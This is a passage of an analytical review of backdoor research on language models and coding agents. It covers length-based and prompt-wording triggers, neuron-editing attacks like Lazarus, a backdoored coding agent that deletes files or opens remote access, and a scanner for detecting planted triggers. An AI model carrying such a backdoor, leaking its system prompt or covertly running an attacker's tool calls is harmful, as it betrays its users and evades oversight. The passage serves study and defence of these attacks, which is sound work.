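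The false trigger rate can differ greatly between attacks with similar ASRs and clean accuracies. When Llama 2 7B was used to detect hateful tweets, VPI and a composite attack both had an ASR of 100%, with clean accuracies of 91.5% and 92.5% respectively. VPI's false trigger rate was 10.5%, much of which could be ordinary mistakes. The composite attack's was 99%, so almost any wrong trigger set it off.

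Even the ASR of one named attack on one model can vary widely between benchmarks. Both groups tested BadNets and VPI on harmful requests from the same public collection, AdvBench:

| Attack | Model | ASR in Li and colleagues | ASR in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Llama 2 7B | 87.9% | 44.0% |
| VPI | Llama 2 7B | 81.8% | 14.8% |
| BadNets | Llama 2 13B | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| VPI | Llama 2 13B | 96.0% | 78.3% |
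| BadNets | Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| VPI | Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 80.3% |

The two benchmarks nearly agree on Mistral, which hardly refused anything to begin with, and disagree most on the smaller Llama 2. Differences in the poisoned data, the exact triggers or the scoring could explain the disagreement. Scoring is a likely source of trouble because answers scored as harmful are often less harmful than the label suggests. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which builds on the work of Li and colleagues, counts any response to a harmful request as a success unless it is a refusal, so even vague or wrong instructions qualify. Rando and colleagues note that the model in their competition had very limited ability to explain illegal activities, and that what it could explain was usually easy to find online.

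## Triggers that are not words

An attacker's secret phrase must appear in the prompt, where a filter can look for it. A trigger that is a subject, such as Joe Biden, is harder to filter but still shows in the text. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo trained models whose backdoors respond to the length of the input instead of its words.

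### Why a model can sense length

Most language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a prompt at once. A mechanism called attention compares the tokens and updates each one with information from the relevant ones. Attention alone ignores order, so "dog bites man" would look the same as "man bites dog". Developers therefore add positional encoding, which is numerical information about each token's position.

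Many open-weight models use rotary positional encoding, which rotates the vector representing each token by an angle that grows with the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, the effect of position depends on the distance between them. The greatest distance is 49 in a prompt of 50 tokens and 99 in a prompt of 100. Every prompt therefore contains information about its length, whatever its wording, and training can tie a payload to that length as it can to a phrase.

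Wen and colleagues tested this explanation on a model that sorts news articles into four categories. Its backdoor makes it answer "World" when the input has 90 tokens or more. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding 80 to every position does not change the distances between tokens, and the model still answered "World" for 24.2% of the articles. Doubling every position raised the share to 81.7%, and tripling raised it to 100%. Tripling puts the first and last tokens of even a 30-token article 87 positions apart, close to the threshold. Adding blank tokens that attention ignores had no effect.

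A clean model also encodes length in its early layers, but some of that information is lost by the last layers. The backdoored model keeps all of it through the last layer, so the poisoning seems to preserve a signal that was already there.

### What the length trigger achieved

Some experiments test classification, where the model picks one of a few labels and the payload is a wrong label. The others test open-ended generation, where the model writes freely and the payload is text or a command.

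| Payload | Kind of task | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong news category | Classification | 300 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples | 97% to 100% |
| Wrong label | Classification | 90 poisoned examples | 91.4% on average |
| Reveals its system prompt | Generation | Unseen prompts, threshold of 64 tokens, input of 67 or 68 | 100% |
| Emails the conversation to the attacker | Generation | Conversation of 700 tokens or more | 75.0% |
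| Reveals its system prompt | Generation | After retraining on news articles | About 40% |

The classification results held for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In one version of the backdoor, a clean model chose the attacker's category for 25% of the triggered inputs, the rate expected by chance with four categories. A backdoored model chose it for 96.9%, a gain of about 72 points.

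Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that 90 poisoned examples are few enough to slip into a crowdsourced training set. That number comes from classification, so it is weak evidence of how many examples it takes to make a model reveal its instructions or send an email. The datasets were also small. Ninety poisoned examples would be about 3% of the total if the clean part stayed at 3,000.

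A larger dataset might weaken the attack considerably, because its ordinary long examples would contain the trigger and contradict the poison, as ordinary examples about Biden did in Yan and colleagues' experiments. Wen and colleagues tried adding up to 100 such examples. The ASR was still 94.9% when the trigger was a length threshold, but it fell from 96.9% to 78.1% when the trigger was one exact length. Those last two figures would fit a test of only 32 inputs, in which case the attack failed on six more of them. A realistic instruction dataset could contain thousands of long examples, and the experiment can't show whether 90 poisoned ones would outweigh them.

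### Revealing instructions it has never seen

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before a user's messages, may contain business secrets. Wen and colleagues used poisoned examples to train a model to repeat its system prompt when the input is long enough. They used only ten system prompts in these examples, then tested the model with others.

The model had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given. At 67 tokens, three above the threshold, it reproduced the new system prompt exactly in every trial. It could also usually copy random strings of characters, which it could not have memorised or guessed. The success rates for ordinary system prompts change in steps of five percentage points, which suggests 20 trials at each length. Twenty successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate as low as 86%.

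At 60 tokens, four short of the threshold, the model already revealed its instructions 15% of the time. Nearby positions have similar encodings, so the model learns something closer to a gradual increase than a sharp cutoff. Near-trigger accuracy is therefore poor, and inputs come close to a trigger length much more often than they come close to a secret phrase.

Retraining the model to sort news articles reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The retrained model sorted articles almost as accurately as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy on the new task did not reveal that the backdoor still often worked. This result comes from one model and one unrelated task, and the developer was not trying to remove the backdoor.

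### A conversation that grows into the trigger

A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation again with each new message, so the input keeps getting longer. A backdoor set to activate when the input reaches a certain number of tokens can therefore be triggered even if the attacker is absent and the user types nothing unusual. Wen and colleagues call this a "time bomb".

They trained a model to add a tool call that would email the conversation to an attacker's address, and simulated ordinary conversations with it.

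| Length of conversation | Trials | Tool call written | Tool call with the right conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the model wrote the call in 25 of 32 trials, and in 24 of them (75% of all trials) the call contained the right conversation. With so few trials, the true rate of correct calls could be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. An email counted as right if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation, so the test did not establish that the model copied all of it. The experiment also did not assume that the call would run. Some applications run a model's tool calls automatically, while others ask the user first. Wen and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

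To keep the backdoor hidden from the developer, the attacker also has to set a threshold longer than the conversations the developer tests but shorter than the ones users have. Seven hundred tokens is about 500 words of English, and an agent's instructions and tool descriptions can exceed that before the user types anything, so the backdoor would activate in the developer's first trial. Thresholds of many thousands of tokens might work as well, but these results come from much shorter inputs.

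Leakage also makes the backdoor harder to hide, because one in 100 short conversations already produced the email call.

### The wording of the task as the trigger

ProAttack hides its trigger in the instruction that tells a model what to do. Zhao, Wen and colleagues published the attack in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023), nearly three years before Help Net Security covered it in *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (March 2026).

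A developer training a model to judge the tone of film reviews may put a question about tone before each review, and that question can be worded in many ways. An attacker can poison the training data by using one wording only for reviews in a single category and a different wording for the rest. Every label is correct, so a person checking the examples one by one finds no mistakes. The model learns to associate the first wording with that category, and later assigns that category to any review that follows the wording. Attacks that keep the labels correct are called clean-label attacks.

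With plentiful training data, the attack success rate was between 99% and 100% on three classification datasets, using versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. With very little data, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 83% to 100%.

The "handful" in the press headline comes from these smaller tests. On the largest model, six poisoned examples gave an ASR above 95% on four of five datasets and 64% on the fifth. But most of the datasets had only 16 examples per category, so with two categories, six examples are 19% of the training data, far more than an outsider could expect to control.

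The trigger is also less precise than the ASR suggests. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) points out that parts of the trigger wording, or similar wordings, can also activate the backdoor. People commonly use such wordings for the same task, so they could activate it by accident.

The team later tried ProAttack on summaries of radiology reports, where the payload was a statement that the patient needed no treatment. The attack worked 78% to 81% of the time, according to *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), an account by the team's university, NTU in Singapore. This is the closest ProAttack comes to open-ended generation, and its success rate was about 20 percentage points lower than in the best classification tests. The payload was still a fixed statement, which is closer to a label than a slanted essay or a working command would be.

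### Training fewer parameters

The ProAttack team also proposed a defence that limits how much training can change the model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. Suppose one layer of a model has a table of 1,024 × 1,024 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all 1,048,576 of them. LoRA leaves them fixed, trains two smaller tables of 1,024 × r and r × 1,024 numbers, and adds their product to the original. The number r is the rank. At a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

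Help Net Security reports that using LoRA at a low rank substantially lowered ProAttack's success rate and mostly preserved accuracy on clean inputs. The attack's success rate rose again at higher ranks. Shuai Zhao, the first author, told the outlet that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA is of limited use as a general defence.

The length trigger supports his caution. In Wen and colleagues' classification tests, the ASR stayed at 100% with LoRA at ranks of 8, 16 and 32. The results probably differ because ProAttack's labels are correct, so a model with little room to change can fit those examples from the reviews alone, without learning the trigger. The length attack uses wrong labels, which the model can fit only by learning something that separates the poisoned examples from the rest.

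LoRA can even be a disadvantage if the backdoor is already in the model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that LoRA often fails to overwrite an existing backdoor because its updates are too weak and point in the wrong directions. Training fewer parameters may therefore help a developer who trusts the model but not the data, but removing a backdoor from a doubtful model with trusted data may require training more of them.

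### The model's own answer as the trigger

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the model, rather than the attacker, writes the trigger. The attacker first asks a harmless question that is likely to draw out a certain uncommon English word. If the backdoored model uses the word in its answer, the word becomes part of the conversation, and the model then complies with a harmful request in the next message.

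These tests used open-ended generation on four chat models. At the lowest dose, 50 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model complying after the word, and another 50 showed it refusing the same requests when the word was absent. Each test had 100 conversations of two turns, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Word appeared in first answer | Complied after the word | Complied without the word |
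|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 60 | 4 of 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 49 | 2 of 51 |
| Gemma 7B | 25 | 25 | 13 of 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 31 | 0 of 63 |

The reported attack success rate, between 84% and 100%, counts only the conversations in which the word appeared. The whole attack worked in 165 of all 400 conversations, or 41%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a real attacker would choose better questions, and they found five that drew out the word in all 200 attempts for each model. They did not follow those questions with harmful requests, but the whole attack would probably succeed at close to the reported rate.

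The last column suggests that Gemma's backdoor is not tied to the word alone. When the first question was meant to draw out the word but failed to, Gemma complied 17% of the time, compared with 1% after an unrelated first question. The model may have learned to react partly to the subject of the conversation.

In the data Zhang and colleagues checked, the word appeared in at most about one in 500 exchanges between a user and an assistant. These chance appearances would rarely expose the backdoor, because the user must also make a harmful request afterwards. In the tests, that request came immediately after the word, so it is unknown whether the trigger would still work many messages later.

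### What a prompt filter misses

A filter that looks for strange words in the user's messages cannot detect any of these three attacks. Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences against the length trigger, and none detected it reliably. They add that a defender who knows about such triggers can test for them by giving the model inputs that have the same meaning but different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in behaviour.

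Searching for a length trigger is much easier than searching for a secret phrase, because there are few lengths to try. If the trigger is any input above a certain length, a single long enough input will exceed it. Even an exact length comes up more often than a secret phrase. If prompts were spread evenly over 1,000 lengths, a test of 100,000 prompts would include each length about 100 times. An attacker can make the trigger rarer by also requiring a certain word, as Wen and colleagues showed, but a filter can then check for that word.

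For ProAttack, where a prompt's wording came from matters more than how it reads. Zhao told Help Net Security that people often use prompt templates shared by others, which would let an attacker spread both the poisoned examples and the wording that activates them. A developer could write a new instruction for the same task and compare the model's answers to the two prompts.

A defender against the answer-side attack has to read the model's messages as well as the user's, and an ordinary word there would hardly look suspicious. The harmful request is still visible, however. A separate program that screens requests for harm does not rely on the backdoored model to refuse, so the trigger gives the attacker no direct advantage against it.

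Checks on the model's output also work when the trigger is unknown. A company knows its own system prompt and can block answers that repeat it word for word. Help Net Security recommends asking a person to confirm tool calls. This could stop the email in the "time bomb" experiment, whether a phrase, a subject or the length of the conversation had triggered it.

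## Agents that run an attacker's command

Asking a person to confirm every tool call is practical when an assistant sends an occasional email, but much less so when an agent works unattended for hours with privileged access to a computer. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many agents now work this way. A backdoor in such an agent needs to produce only one short command at the right moment.

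### How text becomes an action

A language model produces only text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a program called a harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model gives its final answer. An agent asked to fix a failing test may repeat the loop many times as it reads files, edits them and reruns the test.

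A trigger can reach the agent through the user's request or through anything a tool returns. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the trigger is the name of a company's live database server. A test program prints the name when it connects to the server, so the user never typed it and may not know it appeared.

The payload has to be in the format the harness parses, because a harness won't run a command that the model merely mentions in prose. But a command of only a few tokens can fetch a longer program from the attacker's server and run it, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The damage then no longer depends on the model, so replacing the checkpoint would not remove a program that was already running.

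The damage depends on what the harness lets the agent do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an agent without write access cannot delete protected files, and that a model on a computer without network access cannot send data out, even if its weights contain a backdoor. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company uses the same compromised agent on developers' laptops, on the servers that build its software, and for managing its cloud accounts. A routine email carries the trigger to every copy, and they all fail together because they share the same flaw. Some copies can only draft text, while others can delete whole repositories. If the agent's account can also change the backups, the company may be unable to restore what it lost. The same attack success rate (ASR) can therefore lead to very different amounts of damage at different companies.

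### Rewriting idle neurons

Lazarus, the attack that Zeng and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plants a command in a finished model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. A neuron here is a small unit that computes one number, its activation, from the text so far. A transformer has a block of neurons in each layer, and the block's output is

a₁(h) × w₁ + a₂(h) × w₂ + … + a_N(h) × w_N

where h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, a_n(h) is the activation of neuron n, and w_n is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes in proportion to its activation. In the last layer, this sum directly affects which token the model writes next. The last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open-weight model that NVIDIA built for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons.

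Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical. When they switched off 128 neurons in Nemotron or the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the average divergence was below 0.001. By a standard inequality, the average share of probability that shifts between tokens is therefore at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2%. The attack needs only six or seven neurons for a short command, so an attacker has many to choose from.

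The attacker gives each chosen neuron new weights, so that it barely activates on ordinary text but activates strongly when the trigger is present. It then makes one particular token the most likely to come next. The next neuron responds to the trigger followed by that token and supplies the second token of the command, and so on until the command is complete. The attacker leaves the rest of the model unchanged and doesn't have to poison any training data.

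Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions. Their guarantee that ordinary behaviour is preserved also requires the model's internal state after the trigger to be clearly separable from its state on ordinary text. This seems roughly true in practice. In all three models they studied, a simple classifier given only the numbers entering the last block distinguished triggered text from other text with over 96% accuracy. Those numbers already reflect the presence of the trigger, so the edited neurons only have to react to it.

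Li and colleagues attributed the weak results of BadEdit's weight editing on Llama models to redundancy, which makes the right parameters hard to find. But Lazarus uses spare neurons and doesn't need to find the ones responsible for anything, so spare capacity helps the attacker. It worked on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, though not equally well.

In February 2026, Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea, that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. Zeng and colleagues describe the discovery as autonomous, but according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, had asked Claude to investigate whether a model could be backdoored without retraining. An attacker with a similar agent might therefore need less mathematical expertise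 than the attack appears to require.

### What the Lazarus success rates count

In the main results, the trigger appears in the agent's own text or in the output of a tool.

| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used to fit the edit | ASR | Leakage observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None |
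| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None |

To measure these rates, the researchers recorded the unedited model working as an agent, then checked whether the edited model's predictions after the trigger contained the complete payload, a harmless command that prints a marker. An ASR of 98.8% therefore means that the model would almost always write the command at that point. The rate doesn't measure whether an attacker would have gained access to any system.

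Zeng and colleagues also let the edited Nemotron model write freely for up to two responses. It produced the payload in 98.9% of runs when the trigger was in the request and 98.7% when it was in later text. For the second kind of trigger, the model also produced the payload in 3 of the 2,169 runs without the trigger (0.14%). At that rate, a company that gave such an agent 1,000 tasks a day would see an unexplained command about ten times a week.

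The attack used more data than the 23 examples (7 with the trigger and 16 without). The researchers had already chosen the neurons using a much larger set of recordings, and they used a separate validation set to pick the best of 18 settings. Still, anyone who can run an open-weight model can record it as it runs, so a lack of data is unlikely to stop an attacker.

Nemotron also had the easier test. Its recordings came from a single agent harness, while Qwen's final test included a harness that was not used to fit the edit. Qwen's ASR was 98.2% on validation data, which did not include that harness, but 83.7% in the final test. The third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, had validation figures of 98.7% with the trigger in the request and 100% with it in later text. Gemma went through the same broader procedure as Qwen, so its validation figures may also overstate how well the attack would work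 in a new harness.

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried to make one edit work across harnesses. They edited 60 neurons in Qwen, ten times as many as before, and used a command that would delete a decoy folder. A run counted as a success only if the model predicted the whole action correctly, including the formatting each harness requires.

| Harness | Format used in fitting | Triggered runs | Whole action correct |
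|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 131 | 74.8% |
| SWE-agent | No | 55 | 40.0% |
| terminus-2 | Yes | 130 | 26.2% |

The 40% rate on the unfamiliar format comes from 22 of 55 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 53%. The poor result for terminus-2 is mostly due to punctuation errors. In 88 of its 96 failures, the model got every token of the command right and made a mistake only in the surrounding text. An attacker who fixed those mistakes would succeed about 94% of the time, but without those fixes, a strict harness would have rejected most of the calls.

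The choice of triggers leaves a larger gap. For the tests with a trigger in later text, Zeng and colleagues got plenty of examples by picking ordinary words that appeared in about half of the agents' recorded runs, such as the name of a popular web framework. A real backdoor that went off that often would soon be found. The surrounding work may also have helped the edit, since a classifier given only the text before the trigger could predict better than chance whether the trigger was coming.

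A real attacker would want a rarer trigger, such as the first day of 2027, the date in the paper's opening example. That backdoor would have to ignore the last day of 2026, which looks very similar. Zeng and colleagues do not report near-trigger accuracy, so it is unclear how well an edited neuron would distinguish the two dates. One demonstration did use a plausible trigger. TechRadar describes a Nemotron agent with ten edited neurons that spent three turns repairing a web server as asked. When the server refused a connection, an error programmers often see, the agent told the computer to download and run an outside script.

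Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the edit. Qwen completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit and 37 after it, with either kind of trigger. It had only one attempt at each task, so a difference of four could easily be chance. Its score on the 2025 problems of a mathematics competition fell from 61.7% to 57.5% with one edit and to 60.4% with the other. Its score on the 2026 problems hardly changed.

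The attacker mainly needs write access to the weights. Someone who publishes an altered copy of an open-weight model already has this access and needs only a victim who downloads the copy. Reaching a model that a company stores privately is harder. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in, and Zeng and colleagues add an employee who can change the weights before release. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" and that this is a supply-chain attack in "a rather cinematic wardrobe". He is right that the hard part, getting access, is an old problem. An intruder who can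 rewrite a company's stored model can probably do other harm there too, though few other methods would be as hard for the company's ordinary tests to detect.

### Training a backdoor into a coding agent

Lazarus always writes the same text. Attackers can instead train a model to make a malicious tool call while it continues a longer task. Researchers had already done this with simpler agents. In BadAgent (Wang and colleagues, 2024), the trigger could be in the user's request or in what a tool returned. In related work by Yang and colleagues (2024), poisoned shopping and tool-using agents took a malicious step midway but still gave the expected final answer. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that those tasks were short and the models outdated. They set out to backdoor models that reason at length and work through modern coding harnesses.

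The experiments used two small open-weight models that people can run on their own computers, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The imagined attacker fine-tunes the model, publishes the checkpoint with a harmless description, and has no control over it after that. The trigger is a made-up keyword that reaches the model in a tool result, for example as a file name or a line in a file. One payload deletes the agent's working files, another sends the attacker every command typed on the computer, and a third lets the attacker connect remotely. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished notes in some code. The agent makes the malicious tool call alongside the search, and its final reply mentions only the notes.

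Syros and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the harness ran the call and the call had its intended effect. This is much stricter than judging the predicted text, so the rates below are not comparable with those for Lazarus. They tested the models on unused tasks from the collection that supplied the training data, and on five well-known open-source repositories where they had inserted the keyword.

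| Payload | Parameters | Familiar kind of task, less poison | New repositories, less poison | New repositories, more poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | 4 billion | 95.3% | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| Deletes files | 9 billion | 100.0% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leaks commands | 4 billion | 92.2% | 32.7% | 94.8% |
| Leaks commands | 9 billion | 95.3% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Remote access | 4 billion | 85.9% | 44.3% | 89.7% |
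| Remote access | 9 billion | 96.9% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

With less poisoned training data, the backdoor seemed almost fully effective on familiar tasks but failed about half the time in new repositories. A researcher who tested only on familiar tasks would have greatly overestimated the attack. Many of the success rates in this field come from tests on inputs much like the training examples.

Syros and colleagues used large amounts of poisoned data, equal to 25% or 50% of the original number of clean examples. They also added one extra clean example for every poisoned one, so poisoned examples made up about a sixth of the training set in the weaker version and a quarter in the stronger. Only someone who runs the training could add that much, so these results don't suggest that an outsider could plant such a backdoor by slipping a few examples into a developer's data.

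The models rarely made the call without the keyword. Leakage in those trials was zero in every condition but one, where it averaged 5%, all from a single repository in which a quarter of the trials leaked. The models also rarely got the call wrong. Some calls failed in only one of the twelve conditions on new repositories, where the smaller model attempted to leak commands in 41.3% of trials and succeeded in 32.7%. When the attack failed, it was usually because the model did not react to the keyword.

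That reaction depended heavily on the model's written reasoning. In the poisoned examples, the model's reasoning included a note that the trigger was present. When the researchers left out those notes and changed nothing else, success in new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Backdoors without written reasoning worked well in Hubinger's experiments, but those models only had to write a sentence or flawed code, while these had to interrupt a long task with a well-formed tool call. The dependence may weaken as models get larger. On familiar tasks without the notes, the larger model still succeeded in 60.9% of trials, compared with 1.6% for the smaller one. Syros and colleagues leave open what a much larger model would do.

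### What the victim sees

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at coding, which is the first thing a person choosing a coding model will look at. Syros and colleagues then briefly trained both models with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The scores below are average rewards on two sets of coding tasks, measured without the trigger, and the ASR is for the payload that leaks commands.

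| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | |
| 4 billion, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after further training | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | |
| 9 billion, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after further training | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

According to Syros and colleagues, a backdoored model can outperform the clean one, which would give victims a reason to prefer it. In these averages, only one model does so, on one of the two benchmarks. The larger model had barely recovered on the first benchmark and not at all on the second. Much of its remaining loss came from runs that hit the time limit, because the fine-tuning had taught it to reason for longer. With those runs excluded, it beats the clean model on TerminalBench-Lite (57.8% to 51.3%) and comes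 close on SWE-bench Verified (57.9% to 59.2%). The clean models had no further training of this kind, and might have improved just as much with it. The backdoor may therefore still reduce performance, but a victim could not detect this by comparing two published checkpoints.

The extra training left the attack success rate (ASR) almost unchanged. Zhan and colleagues found the same with reinforcement learning, but their backdoor had already lost most of its strength during clean supervised fine-tuning. Syros and colleagues conclude that training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. Their evidence supports this for reinforcement learning on coding tasks, but they offer little evidence on what happens when a customer fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean examples.

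According to Zeng and colleagues, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda and colleagues, 2026) also plants malicious tool calls, by combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. This takes more work than adding a few poisoned examples to a chat model's training data. Syros and colleagues accept that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, but expect it to become easier as tools improve.

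All of these attacks assume that the harness will run what the model writes. Syros and colleagues ran the calls in isolated test environments with the harness's own privileges, which on a real computer are often the same as the user's. They did not study settings in which a person steps in during the task. The attacker also has to get the keyword, a made-up word, into a file or web page that the victim's agent will read. An accepted contribution may be enough for a popular open-source project, but getting the word into a company's private code could be very difficult.

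### When the harness is part of the trigger

The attacker also can't choose which harness the victim uses. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoors on examples in Claude Code's format, then ran the same models in two other harnesses without adapting them.

| Harness | ASR, 4 billion parameters | ASR, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

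Pi's tool for running commands closely resembles Claude Code's, while Codex expects the command in a different structure. The fall in success is therefore probably due to the same format problem that affected Lazarus, although it affected the trained models less. When these models did make the call in an unfamiliar harness, they nearly always reproduced the payload correctly.

An attacker can also target users of a particular harness. In one experiment, the model was meant to make the malicious call only if the keyword appeared and the harness offered a tool specific to Claude Code. When both conditions were met, the ASR was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. When the researchers removed the tool or ran the model in Pi, the keyword never triggered the call. Someone who tested the checkpoint in one harness and later used it in another could therefore have typed the exact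 keyword during testing and seen a normal answer. However, the larger model also made the malicious call in 1% to 5% of the trials where the keyword was absent.

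## Finding and removing a backdoor

A customer can test a downloaded checkpoint for months without ever typing the trigger. But the customer has the weights, so they can examine what happens inside the model as it runs. Several recent methods use this access to look for a backdoor, and others try to remove one without finding it first.

### Signs of a planted trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft's security researchers designed to check large collections of shared models. Running it requires the model's files, but not the trigger or any example of the payload. The scanner relies on three findings about backdoored models.

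Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. If a chat model receives only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it generates a message, often one that resembles its training data. Backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. In models trained to write a fixed hostile sentence, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model. Half of these models' fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave them many chances to memorise it. A trigger from 250 documents scattered through a pretraining set, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, would probably leak less.

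The trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Its tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The output becomes less random, which the researchers measure by entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of each possible next token. H is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and about 3 if it hesitates equally between 20. When the payload is a fixed sentence, a trigger brings H close to zero. It falls less when the payload is flawed code, because the code still depends on the request.

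Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests after one nonsense string. With a different nonsense word, the model answered 33 of 99 requests, compared with 5 without a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words produce harmful answers.

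### The scanner's four steps

1. The scanner gives the model the opening marker and collects what it writes under 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each recurring fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction, and keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
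4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines the signs described above:

score = a × attention from the prompt to the fragment + b × entropy of the output + c × log-probability of the model's normal answer

The fixed weights are a, b and c. A low score is suspicious because it means that attention from the prompt to the fragment is low, the model assigns unusually high probability to its output, and that output differs from its normal answer.

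In step 4, the scanner tests for fixed payloads by giving the model 24 unrelated questions and measuring how similar its answers are. A fragment that turns all the answers into the same sentence exposes the backdoor. For flawed code, the scanner counts vulnerabilities and flags a model if a fragment at least doubles their number. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the search but less true of the final decision, because someone has to choose a test that would detect the payload.

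### Forty-seven models and two triggers

The researchers copied the two backdoors from Hubinger's 2024 experiment, with small changes to the code version. They trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Hostile sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
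| Hostile sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Hostile sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Hostile sentence | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Hostile sentence | Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Flawed code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Flawed code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote flawed code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, since a scanner with that rate would flag none of 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

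All 41 fixed-sentence models have the same trigger, and the other six share a different one. The test therefore shows that the scanner works across models and training methods, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with other triggers.

BAIT, an older detector that tries to reconstruct the payload, found fewer of the backdoors than the newer method in the three model families where the two could be compared (43%, 92% and 77%, against 67%, 100% and 83%). BAIT's rates look like fractions of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

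Microsoft describes further limits. The scanner can't check a model that is available only through an online service, and it works best when the payload is fixed. It may also miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model later.

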